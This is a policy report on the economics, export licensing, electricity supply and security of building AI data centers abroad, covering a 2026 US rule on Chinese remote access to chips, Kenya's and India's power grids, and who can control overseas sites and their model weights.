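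The rule doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online store or social network shows each user. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which use them heavily.

It is also hard to check. A chip that ranks videos during the day could train a language model at night. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said that a cloud provider couldn't see what its customers were running, and today an operator that rents out whole servers often can't either. It can count the chips and look up who pays for them, but it may have to take the customer's word for what the chips are doing.

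Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". For an operator that plans to expand, losing its supply of new chips could be worse than a fine. BIS gave the 90 days to existing rental services, not to pending chip sales as Johnson reported. Certain shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance.

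### The five countries and the American exemption

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain, since the best-known diversion cases concern Asia.

*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that the exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American company that rents out large numbers of chips to a Chinese lab still needs a license.

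For a shipment of 10,000 GB300s, the two requirements combine like this:

| Buyer | Site | Use of the chips | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Johor | American customers | No, with monthly reports |
| American cloud company | Johor | Rents 1,000 to a Chinese lab | Yes |
| Malaysian operator | Johor | Malaysian banks | Yes |
| Japanese operator | Johor | Japanese customers | Yes |
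| Japanese operator | Tokyo | Japanese customers | No |
| Japanese operator | Tokyo | Rents 100 to a Chinese lab, its only Chinese customer | No |
| Japanese operator | Tokyo | Rents 1,000 to a Chinese lab | Yes |
| Japanese operator | Tokyo | Rents 1,000 to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Tokyo | Any | Yes, since November 2023 |

Malaysian operators that serve only local banks lose the most from this. Japanese and German companies in Johor have the same problem, although the US government trusts them to buy the same chips at home. A license may take months, and the price and usefulness of an AI chip fall quickly.

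Local companies can still make money from land, buildings and power connections. If Microsoft puts its own chips in a Malaysian company's building, Microsoft receives the chips and the exemption should apply. The exemption is less certain to apply if the Malaysian company buys chips to rent to Microsoft. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", but a customer that only rents never receives a chip, so BIS might regard the Malaysian company as the end user. It is safer for the American company to own the chips, so the rule pushes Southeast Asian operators toward renting out space rather than chips.

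The exemption has no limit on quantity, so an American company could place all of its computing power in Malaysia, which the repealed tier system would have prevented.

The listing also affects chip designers in the five countries. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip unless there is evidence otherwise. BIS gives designers in countries with a license requirement fewer ways to provide that evidence, so a Singaporean designer of car chips, for example, may find it harder to order from TSMC.

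### Who wrote the rule

In its announcement, BIS credited the rule to Treasury officials and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

A week before the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also challenged the department's handling of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and sales stopped in June, but the blacklisting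 came 17 months later, in November 2026.

The Megaspeed scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the decision to write one. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, officials were reportedly drafting a rule on remote access by August 2026. That was well before the Megaspeed case became major news. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and BIS released the rule within days. BIS did not invite comments before releasing the rule, which is already in force, but companies can comment until January 19, 2027.

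Other departments wrote the text, which creates a practical problem for BIS because it will have to interpret their wording to decide what counts as a linked data center or a recommender system.

### Enforcement and past rentals

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule and whether it chose the right countries. The Megaspeed case gives some reason to doubt BIS's capacity. BIS had been investigating the company since 2024 but did not inspect it until June 2025, and that case involved servers, which an inspector can count. Rentals are harder to check because officials need contracts, payment records and proof of who owns the customer, often from a foreign company with no duty to answer them.

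The Commerce and Justice departments say they have a strong enforcement record. Under the current administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Those cases show they can pursue smugglers, but when someone rents chips over a network, there is no shipment to seize.

The rule may still deter violations, because data center companies need to keep their supply of new chips. BIS also says it will consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. A government like Malaysia's has more to lose from those penalties than it gains from Chinese tenants, which makes local officials more likely to help enforce the rule.

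Morrison Foerster objects to another part of the document, where BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2024 could point to the 2009 opinion, in which BIS said providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS could answer that some of these arrangements went beyond ordinary cloud service. If an intermediary bought chips for one Chinese company, which then had exclusive use of them for years, officials might argue that the chips were "for" that company and had needed a license since 2023. How this dispute is resolved could determine whether prosecutors use contracts with past customers as evidence.

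### Early effects on Chinese labs

Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Moonshot's rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One source said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

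Z.AI's delay also has another cause. American labs have made it harder to use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and the same source said this had already held up GLM-5.5. Existing rentals can continue until February 17, so in late November labs were mostly reacting to what they expected to lose. Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, four days after the rule took effect. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with two or three trillion. If true, this would reduce the need for rented chips.

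Experts told AFP that, in the longer term, the restrictions give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). China was already trying hard to do this, so the rule will probably hurt Chinese labs over the next year or two more than it helps Chinese chip development. China's Commerce Ministry has also warned of countermeasures if Washington acts alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

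### Early effects on Southeast Asian operators

Asian data centers have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, The Business Times reports. The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The drop is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but it is small, and rental prices also fall when newer chips arrive.

An operator that owns its chips can keep renting them to non-Chinese customers without a new license, though it needs one to buy more. An operator that has only signed contracts for land and power can look for an American tenant that brings its own chips. The companies in the worst position borrowed money to buy chips for a single Chinese customer and now need either a license or a replacement customer by February.

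American companies are short of sites with power, so they could gain a good deal from this. Operators in Johor have buildings with grid connections and may soon have fewer tenants. If American companies use that space for work they would otherwise have done at home, the rule will have increased American offshoring to Malaysia, although it was directed at China.

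## Kenya and India: a small grid and a large one

American companies can send AI chips to Kenya or India without a license or the monthly reports that BIS now requires for shipments to Malaysia. Electricity is the harder limit in both countries. A 1 GW data center would use nearly half as much electricity as Kenya generates. India's peak demand is almost a hundred times Kenya's, so the same data center would be a much smaller share of demand there, but much of India's generating capacity is unavailable in the evening or far from customers.

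### Chip license status

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official list of country groups, puts Kenya in the broad group B and in none of the D groups that trigger a license for AI chips. India is in no D group either, and the law firm Wiggin and Dana confirms that it belongs to A:5, the group for close partners. Neither country was among the five diversion risks BIS named in November 2026.

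Chinese-owned companies still need a license in both countries (Crowell & Moring, 2026), and the November rule on rentals still applies. Neither rule affects G42, the company behind Kenya's largest AI project, which could import chips there without a license.

### The geothermal data center at Olkaria

Geothermal plants run on steam heated by hot rock underground, so they can power a data center day and night. In March 2024 G42 and the Kenyan operator EcoCloud announced a 100 MW geothermal data center that could grow to 1 GW, according to Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft joined in May, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. Zawya reported that the partners would invest $1 billion and open the first 100 MW within two years. The site is at Olkaria, northwest of Nairobi, in a 342-hectare industrial park that the state-controlled power producer KenGen set up beside its steam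 fields.

The data center was supposed to run Microsoft's Azure cloud for governments and businesses in East Africa, so most of its work would not have been offshored from the US. The budget also suggests a fairly ordinary cloud site, since 100 MW of AI capacity would cost about $3.8 billion at the rate Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE.

Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported in May 2026, the month the site was due to open, that the partners had yet to break ground. According to World Energy, the two-year schedule began only when the parties signed definitive agreements, so it was less firm than it sounded. Also in May 2026, Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) described the data center as under construction. It may have been confused with a smaller project of EcoCloud's own, which broke ground in the same park in 2023.

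Nobody has formally cancelled Microsoft and G42's data center at Olkaria, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*. In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) called the project suspended. A month later, Microsoft put Angela Nganga, a government relations specialist, in charge of East Africa. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called Olkaria the company's most stalled African project.

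Ruto blames electricity, saying that the data center would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity and that to switch it on, "we would need to shut off power for half the country". That applies to the 1 GW ambition, which was years away at best. The first phase would have needed about 3%. Ruto was also arguing for a $38 billion infrastructure program at the time, and he faces an election in 2027.

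People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the cause was instead a dispute over guaranteed payments. That explains the failure of a 100 MW first phase better than Ruto's account does, although Kenya would have struggled to supply even 100 MW around the clock.

### Both sizes against Kenya's grid

Kenya's electricity demand reached a record 2,549 MW on July 15, 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026). The other Kenyan totals below come from the *Biannual Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026) by EPRA, the energy regulator. The last row assumes the data center draws an average of 80% of its maximum power.

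| Measure | Kenya | 100 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record peak demand | 2,549 MW | 4% | 39% |
| Average generation, second half of 2025 | about 1,770 MW | 6% | 57% |
| Installed capacity on the grid, with imports | 3,193 MW | 3% | 31% |
| Geothermal capacity on the grid | 940 MW | 11% | 106% |
| Electricity generated in a year | about 15.6 TWh | 4.5% | 45% |

Ruto's "half the country" is therefore about right for the full campus, which would need more geothermal capacity than Kenya has.

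Kenya's grid can run short of power in the evening. The country's plants and import contracts can deliver 3,082 MW, 21% more than the record peak, but demand peaks between 7 and 9 p.m., when solar panels produce nothing and the wind may not be blowing. Without solar and wind, 2,446 MW remains, 4% less than the record peak. Kenya Power, the utility that buys and distributes the electricity, calculated a reserve margin of −1.5% for the year to June 2026, according to Business Daily's *How Kenya teetered on the brink of widespread power rationing*. The utility has cut supply to some regions several times during the evening peak.

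When Microsoft and G42 made their announcement, Kenya had spare power at night. Geothermal plants had to cut output between about midnight and 5 a.m. because demand was too low. That surplus is disappearing. If all the unused output EPRA counts fell in those five hours, it averaged about 410 MW in July 2025 but only 100 MW in December, just enough for the data center's first phase. In the evening, extra demand makes Kenya burn more heavy fuel oil and kerosene, so a data center on the grid would run partly on oil even if it were billed as geothermal.

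A battery could solve much of this for a 100 MW site. Two hours of storage would carry the site through the evening peak. Kamau's *Kenya Power seeks new electricity producers to avert blackouts* reports that solar and wind plants produce a surplus during the day, which the site could use to recharge. At $150 to $200 per kilowatt-hour, 200 megawatt-hours of batteries would cost $30 million to $40 million, a small part of a $1 billion project. Batteries would not be enough for a 1 GW site, which at every hour of the day would need more power than Kenya's geothermal plants now produce.

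Kenya is adding generating capacity slowly. Two geothermal plants at Menengai recently began supplying 70 MW after nearly a decade of delays (Kamau, *Menengai geothermal plants deliver 70MW to Kenya's grid*). KenGen has rebuilt its oldest plant, adding 18 MW (The Rio Times, *Kenya’s Oldest Geothermal Plant Is Rebuilt*, 2026). Together these additions would not supply the data center's first phase. KenGen plans another 5,500 MW (Gitonga, *KenGen's ambitious 5,500 MW plan to deal with rising demand for electricity*), and Ruto wants the country to have 10,000 MW by 2030. Reaching Ruto's target would mean adding well over 1,500 MW a year, but Kenya commissioned no new grid-connected plant in the second half of 2025.

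### Why one large load endangers a small grid

Even if Kenya had a gigawatt to spare, supplying it to a single customer would be risky. Kenya Power's managing director explains in Capital FM's *Kenya Power MD Siror explains how supply, demand trigger outages* (2026) that generation has to match demand from second to second. When a large load disconnects suddenly, the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 50 hertz (Hz), while the failure of a large plant makes it fall. If the frequency moves too far in either direction, other plants disconnect to avoid damage, and the failure can spread across the country.

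How fast the frequency moves at first depends on the energy stored in the spinning generators:

change in Hz per second = (50 × power lost) ÷ (2 × H × capacity of running generators)

The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds for which that stored energy could supply the generators' full output. Four seconds is a reasonable value for conventional plants. Kenya's value may be lower because wind, solar and the direct-current line from Ethiopia add little inertia.

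| Grid and lost load | Running generators | Frequency rises by |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 100 MW site | 2,000 MW | 0.3 Hz per second |
| Kenya, 1 GW site | 3,000 MW | 2 Hz per second |
| India, 1 GW site | 200,000 MW | 0.03 Hz per second |

Many power plants disconnect at around 52 Hz. Kenya's control systems would have about one second to react to the loss of the 1 GW site, which is too little time for most turbines to reduce their output. The control systems would have six or seven seconds after the loss of the 100 MW site.

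Data centers do drop off the grid like this. In July 2024 a faulty power line in Northern Virginia caused voltage dips, and about 60 data centers switched to their own backup supply within moments. The grid lost 1,500 MW of demand but stayed up because it is part of one of the largest networks in the world. Kenya's grid has collapsed after losing only a few hundred megawatts of supply. Kenya Power blamed the nationwide blackout of August 2023 on the loss of 270 MW from a wind farm, though the farm's owner said a voltage problem on the grid had forced it off first.

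A 1 GW site would also need several separate lines to the rest of the grid. Olkaria is next to the geothermal plants, so power would normally travel a short distance, but when those plants failed, replacement power would have to come from hydroelectric stations and other countries, hundreds of kilometers away. Backup generators at the site would protect the computers. Running the whole campus on them would take about 400 large diesel units of 2.5 MW each.

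Kenyan customers had an average of 3.5 interruptions and 8.4 hours without power each month in the second half of 2025, against the regulator's targets of 1.1 interruptions and 1.5 hours. Macharia's *Blackouts* reports that the year to June 2026 was worse than the year before. These outages mainly start in local distribution networks, so a data center connected to high-voltage lines beside a power station would avoid most of them, but not a national blackout.

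### Who pays for guaranteed capacity

Data centers usually guarantee payments to their utilities, as Tenaga's customers do in Malaysia, but in Kenya the companies wanted a payment guarantee from the government. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports that Microsoft and G42 asked the government to pay for a set amount of capacity each year, and that talks broke down because it could not commit to as much as Microsoft wanted. The Next Web explains that this was computing capacity that Kenyan public bodies would buy. Semafor reports that the National Treasury had already declined to approve the project's funding request.

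Microsoft had reason to ask for a guarantee, because nobody knows how much cloud computing East African customers would buy. The guarantee would have moved that risk to Kenyan taxpayers, who would have paid for unused servers. Bloomberg's sources said the partners might scale the project back, which would reduce the risk for both sides. Smaller sites are going ahead without such a deal. Nxtra, part of the telecom group Airtel, began building a 44 MW data center near Nairobi in September 2025.

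Electricity raises a similar problem. At the highest voltage, Kenya charges large customers a fixed 200 shillings a month for each kilovolt-ampere of demand, or about $1.9 million a year for a 100 MW site. A new 100 MW geothermal plant costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Kenya Power would have to recover nearly all of the plant's cost from the electricity the data center used. If the site stayed half empty, Kenya Power would still owe the power producer, and other customers would probably cover the shortfall through their bills.

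### India's largest AI sites

Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port in the eastern state of Andhra Pradesh. The hub starts with 1 GW, and Google's partners are Airtel and AdaniConneX, a data center joint venture of the Adani Group. Google is also bringing new undersea cables ashore there, so the site could serve customers in other countries. At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, $15 billion would pay for only about 400 MW, including chips. The chips Google designs cost it less than Nvidia's, and its partners are investing too, but filling the full gigawatt would probably take more money.

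Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's oil, telecoms and retail group, is building a data center next to its refinery at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat. Press reports in January 2025 put the planned capacity at 3 GW. Ambani said in February 2026 that construction had begun and that more than 120 MW would open in the second half of the year, which would be about 4% of the reported plan.

Neither site had a working AI data center at the time of Ambani's speech. India's data centers had a total capacity of about 1.5 GW at the end of 2025, so each of these projects is comparable in size to the country's existing industry. Reliance has hundreds of millions of mobile customers who could use its AI services, and much of the Jamnagar site's capacity would serve them. Google's hub is more likely to take work that the company would otherwise do in the United States, though Google has not said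 how much of the hub's capacity would go to such work.

### How a large grid can still run short

India passed 500 GW of installed generating capacity in 2025, about twice the peak demand of 250 GW it reached in May 2024. A 1 GW data center would add 0.4% to that peak. But as in Kenya, much of the capacity is solar and wind, around 180 GW, which can't be relied on after sunset. Another 20 GW is gas plants that mostly sit idle because imported gas is expensive. If 15% of the roughly 220 GW of coal plants are down for repairs, the country has around 267 GW for a hot evening, a margin of about 7% if demand is still at 250 GW. Reservoirs are also low in the hot months before the monsoon, which reduces hydroelectric output. Evening demand is usually somewhat below the afternoon peak, which eases the strain a little.

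Much of India's new solar capacity is in the western deserts. Developers can build a solar park in less than two years, but a long transmission line often takes twice that. In 2025 grid operators in Rajasthan turned away as much as 4 GW of midday solar power because lines were unfinished. India's worst transmission failure was in July 2012, when overloaded lines between regions set off a blackout that affected more than 600 million people. The country has since joined all its regions into one synchronized grid and built many more lines between them.

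A single state's grid is also much smaller than the national one. Andhra Pradesh has a peak demand of roughly 13 GW, so Google's first gigawatt would add about 8%. The state government wants 6 GW of data centers around Visakhapatnam, nearly half the state's current peak. The national grid can bring in power from other states, but only over lines and substations with spare capacity.

The state-owned distribution companies that buy most of India's power are financially weak. They sell electricity to farmers and poor households below cost, lose about 15% of their supply to theft, unpaid bills and inefficient wires, and have accumulated losses of around 7 trillion rupees (about $80 billion). As a group they made a small profit in the financial year to March 2025, after many years of losses. Weak finances make them slow to upgrade networks or sign long contracts with new plants. By late 2025,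 more than 40 GW of renewable projects had won government auctions but had no signed buyer for their power. A data center can bypass poor local wires by connecting straight to the transmission grid, but someone still has to contract for firm supply.

Coal provides roughly 70% of India's electricity, and a higher share at night. A data center on ordinary grid power would therefore run mostly on coal after dark, even if its owner had signed solar contracts. India also lets new inland coal plants use up to 3 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, so supplying a 1 GW data center at 80% utilization from such plants could take 58 million liters a day. Cooling the data center entirely by evaporation would take about 36 million. Coastal power stations can use seawater instead, and Reliance already desalinates seawater for its refinery at Jamnagar. Visakhapatnam is also on the coast, but a data center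 there that relied on the city's supply would compete with households for water in the dry season.

### Grid power or self-supply

Companies in both countries are considering their own power plants. The Greek company Amaco Energy Group has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data center in Mombasa, on Kenya's coast, that would not use the national grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). The data center would run on liquefied natural gas and still needs approval (Wanzala, *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres*).

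Kenyan grid power is expensive enough to make this worth considering. In December 2025, customers on the highest-voltage lines paid 17.3 shillings (about 13 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, including taxes and fuel charges, compared with 8 or 9 cents for the average American factory. With gas at $12 per million British thermal units, fuel alone would cost about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour at an efficient plant. Adding the cost of the plant itself and a gas import terminal, which Kenya lacks, would probably bring the total close to the grid price or above it. Amaco would gain control over its power supply but depend on gas shipments instead of Kenya Power.

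Self-supply makes more financial sense in India. Large industrial customers pay around 8 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, partly because their bills subsidize farmers and households. Developers have offered solar and wind power backed by storage, matched closely to demand, for about 5 rupees, or just under 6 cents. Delivery over public lines costs extra. A company that buys from an outside producer also pays a surcharge to replace the subsidy it no longer contributes, unless it owns at least 26% of the plant and uses most of its output.

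Reliance plans to supply Jamnagar from its own solar farms and batteries in Gujarat. Google and Adani say they will jointly invest in transmission lines, clean power and storage in Andhra Pradesh. These arrangements shield the data centers from the distribution companies' problems but can worsen them, because the companies lose some of their best-paying customers. Neither project is likely to leave the grid completely, since batteries sized for one night don't last through a cloudy monsoon week.

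### Tax, land and electricity terms

Kenya's special economic zones, industrial areas with their own tax rules, charge companies 10% profit tax for their first ten years instead of the normal 30%. But EPRA lists the same electricity price for a company in a zone as for any other customer connected at 220,000 volts. At night, large users can get half off the energy charge for consumption above a set threshold, which would help a data center that can shift work to those hours.

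India offers far more. Its February 2026 budget exempted foreign cloud companies from Indian tax until 2047 on services they sell to customers abroad from data centers in India. Sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian reseller and don't get the exemption. The tax break therefore rewards offshored work specifically, and it lasts much longer than any generation of chips.

Andhra Pradesh added its own incentives for Google's site. Priyank Kharge, a minister in neighboring Karnataka, said they included land and water at 25% off, free electricity transmission and a full refund of the state's sales tax, and valued the package at 220 billion rupees, about $2.5 billion. Karnataka competes for the same investors, so Kharge had a reason to make the deal look bad, but Andhra's government defended the incentives rather than denying them. By his estimate, the state is giving up about a sixth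 of what Google has promised to spend. A finished data center employs few people, so the state's return depends largely on whether other companies follow Google to the city.

### US–India commitments on chips

India and the United States have made general promises about AI chips but have announced no quantities. In February 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed to draw up a plan for building American-designed AI infrastructure in India, including how to finance and power it. A year later, the two governments announced the framework of a trade deal in which they promised to increase trade in AI processors and other data center equipment. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, with technology one of several categories. It joined Pax Silica the same month, after the UAE.

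The UAE negotiated for a specific number of chips because it needed licenses. India does not need them, so the general wording does it little harm for now. India's position was weaker under the AI Diffusion Rule, which put it in the capped middle tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, a Bangalore think tank, argued that the caps were far above Indian demand and would not have limited the country's purchases for several years. The institution was more concerned that foreign companies' technology offices in India might be refused chips once the country reached its quota.

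Google's announcement three months later made that view of demand look outdated. As a universal operator, Google could have built outside India's 33 MW quota, but a national operator's allowance would have covered only about 210 MW of the 3 GW Reliance planned.

The same difference between Google and Reliance could return if India were added to the November list of diversion risks. Google would barely be affected, but Reliance would have to apply for a license. India has had at least one embarrassing case. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped about 1,100 high-end servers to Russia, some with advanced Nvidia chips.

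## Security and legal control of AI data centers abroad

Power and export licenses decide whether a company can build in a foreign country. Once the site is running, the company also depends on the host's police, courts and utilities. Host countries differ a lot in how independent their courts are. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled a presidential election in 2017, and Indian courts have stopped large industrial projects. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, no elected body or independent court can overrule the ruler. Malaysia falls somewhere in between.

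Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), which Google's charitable arm funded, argues that the risk depends on who operates a site, what it is used for and how closely the host country's aims match those of the US.

### Theft of weights and chips

Physical access to a server allows attacks that are impossible over the internet. Shah and Feldman point out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) that local contractors on short contracts often do routine maintenance. A technician with regular access could plant a device or swap a part for an altered one, and the host's intelligence service can recruit such a technician or order one to help. In the United States, an American company can usually challenge a search in court. In Abu Dhabi, the chairman of the company building the campus is also the national security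 adviser, so a tenant that objected to a search would have no obvious place to appeal.

Chinese intelligence may be more likely than the host government to steal American models, though. A Gulf government caught stealing them would risk its chip supply, and it can get access to them by contract. Chinese intelligence has no such reason to hold back, so the models' security depends heavily on how well the host keeps it out.

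Shah and Feldman worry most about colocation, in which several companies rent space in one building. Colocation accounts for roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and landlords rarely reveal who the other tenants are, so an American company could end up beside a Chinese one. That could easily happen in Johor, where companies from both countries are looking for space. Sharing a building is less likely when training the most advanced models, because that takes whole buildings. Shah and Feldman don't describe a case of anyone stealing model weights this way.

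*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts, expects sites outside the West to be especially vulnerable. It also finds that AI data centers in general are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states, partly because companies spend too little on security when they don't bear the full cost of a breach. Building abroad therefore adds to a risk that US sites already face, though the report doesn't estimate by how much.

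Chips are easier to account for than model weights, because a stolen chip leaves an empty slot, while weights can be copied without removing the original.

### Training abroad and serving abroad

A training site holds the weights, the training data and evidence of the developer's methods, but may need them for only a few months. A site that serves the finished model keeps a copy of the weights for as long as customers use the model there, and a company with such sites in ten countries keeps copies in all ten. Serving a model abroad can therefore expose its weights to more people than one foreign training run would, although it reveals less about how the company made the model.

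Weights are bulky, which helps the defender more at a serving site. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each number uses one byte. Suppose the site writes a million tokens (word fragments) a second for its customers, at about 4 bytes each. Copying the weights at the same rate as the answers would take:

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 4 megabytes per second = 250,000 seconds ≈ 3 days

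An operator that capped outgoing traffic near that level would have days to notice a theft, and the theft would slow customers' answers. A service that produces video would need a much higher cap. A training site has to send out the whole finished model, so a large transfer looks normal there. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data center for running AI models that could resist attacks by the most capable states. The design divides the site into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. RAND says companies could build one now with proven technology. But the software is fixed, and connections and physical access are restricted, so RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response. They would be hard to use for a commercial service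 that changes its model every few weeks.

### Security standards

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, and RAND's design aims for the highest. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 is meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operation. Level 3 isn't designed to stop foreign intelligence services, which are the main threat at a site where they have easy local access.

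These levels are not law. IAPS found no security standard specifically for AI data centers and urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write one. NIST has started this work. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft it published in July, compares AI data centers with older supercomputers and looks for gaps in their security. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on a level 3 standard from RAND and on a framework from the government's AI standards center. In the meantime, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from the strictest set of general federal controls and noting where the networks that link AI chips need extra protection.

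According to Shah and Feldman, the AI Diffusion Rule required companies to keep the most advanced model weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Now that the rule is gone, an American company mostly decides for itself how to protect its best model in Johor or Abu Dhabi.

### Which governments can give orders

A government can claim authority over a data center because it stands on its territory, or because the company running it is one of its own. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, explain that these claims often overlap, and that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control. In practice, the powers divide roughly like this:

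| Government | What it can compel | What it cannot easily do |
|---|---|---|
| Host country | Entry, seizure of equipment, records from local staff, disconnection from the grid | Make engineers in another country hand over passwords |
| Operator's home country | Disclosure of data the operator controls, suspension of a customer | Enter the building |
| Customer's home country | Disclosure of the customer's own data, limits on what it trains | Give orders to a foreign operator |
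| Country where the customer sells its AI | Safety documents, fines, withdrawal from that market | Stop sales elsewhere |

Since 2018, US law has required American cloud companies to hand over data they control when they receive a valid order, even if the data is stored abroad. A customer of an American cloud in Riyadh therefore has to consider orders from both US and Saudi authorities. China claims powers over its own companies similar to those the US has over American ones.

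Foreign sanctions can interrupt a company's software services even when its own government has not imposed any. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. India had not sanctioned Nayara, but Microsoft, an American company, then suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

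The US government can exert control over many data centers abroad through the American companies that operate them. Orders to an operator can also affect chips that are already running, whereas export controls mainly affect new shipments. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% by investment value. Chinese companies operated 5% by value. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36%, so American companies accounted for three quarters of the value with a known operator. They stopped collecting data in 2024, before the large Gulf deals.

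Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up part of its legal authority over some data centers on its soil. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would allow "data embassies", private data centers governed by a foreign country's law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government could have its own hub, with privileges like an embassy's, or share one with an operator. A cloud company could set up a "virtual" hub with only the regulator's approval.

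The weakness of this arrangement is that the host country still controls the site. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* warns that Saudi authorities could intervene in a virtual hub at any time if they thought it threatened national interests. The draft law gives guest countries 120 days to retrieve their data, EnterpriseAM reports. That is long enough to copy a model's weights but far too short to find a new site for a gigawatt of chips.

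### Whether moving a site escapes AI safety laws

Moving a data center abroad mostly doesn't exempt its owner from AI safety laws. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the chips are. If a GB300 does about 10^15 useful operations a second in training, 100,000 of them, enough to fill the first 200 MW at Stargate UAE, would pass the threshold in about 12 days. OpenAI would have the same duties for a model trained there as for one trained in California.

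An Emirati company that trained a model only for Emirati customers could avoid both laws, even if it rented its chips in Norway. Whether the laws apply depends on who the developer is and where it sells.

Unlike the safety laws, copyright law depends on where the copying happens. Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London but in 2025 dropped its main claim about training, because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The home country's environmental permits, noise limits and labor law also stop applying when a site moves abroad. The safety laws become harder to enforce, since a Californian investigator can demand documents from OpenAI but cannot inspect a data center in Abu Dhabi.

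The answer could change if lawmakers regulate large clusters directly, for example by licensing them or limiting how much computing they may do. Companies could then avoid those rules by building abroad, unless the US government made the same rules a condition of exporting the chips.

### What a host could do, and how Washington could respond

A company can still choose another country until its chips arrive. After that, its investment is tied up in the host country, and the government there has more bargaining power. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, an idea they developed from mines and oil fields. Chips are less worth seizing than an oil field because they lose value fast. If chips make up two thirds of Stargate UAE's estimated $37.9 billion cost and their value halves every two years, $25 billion of chips would be worth about $6 billion after four years. A government that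 seized them would also need American suppliers to replace them.

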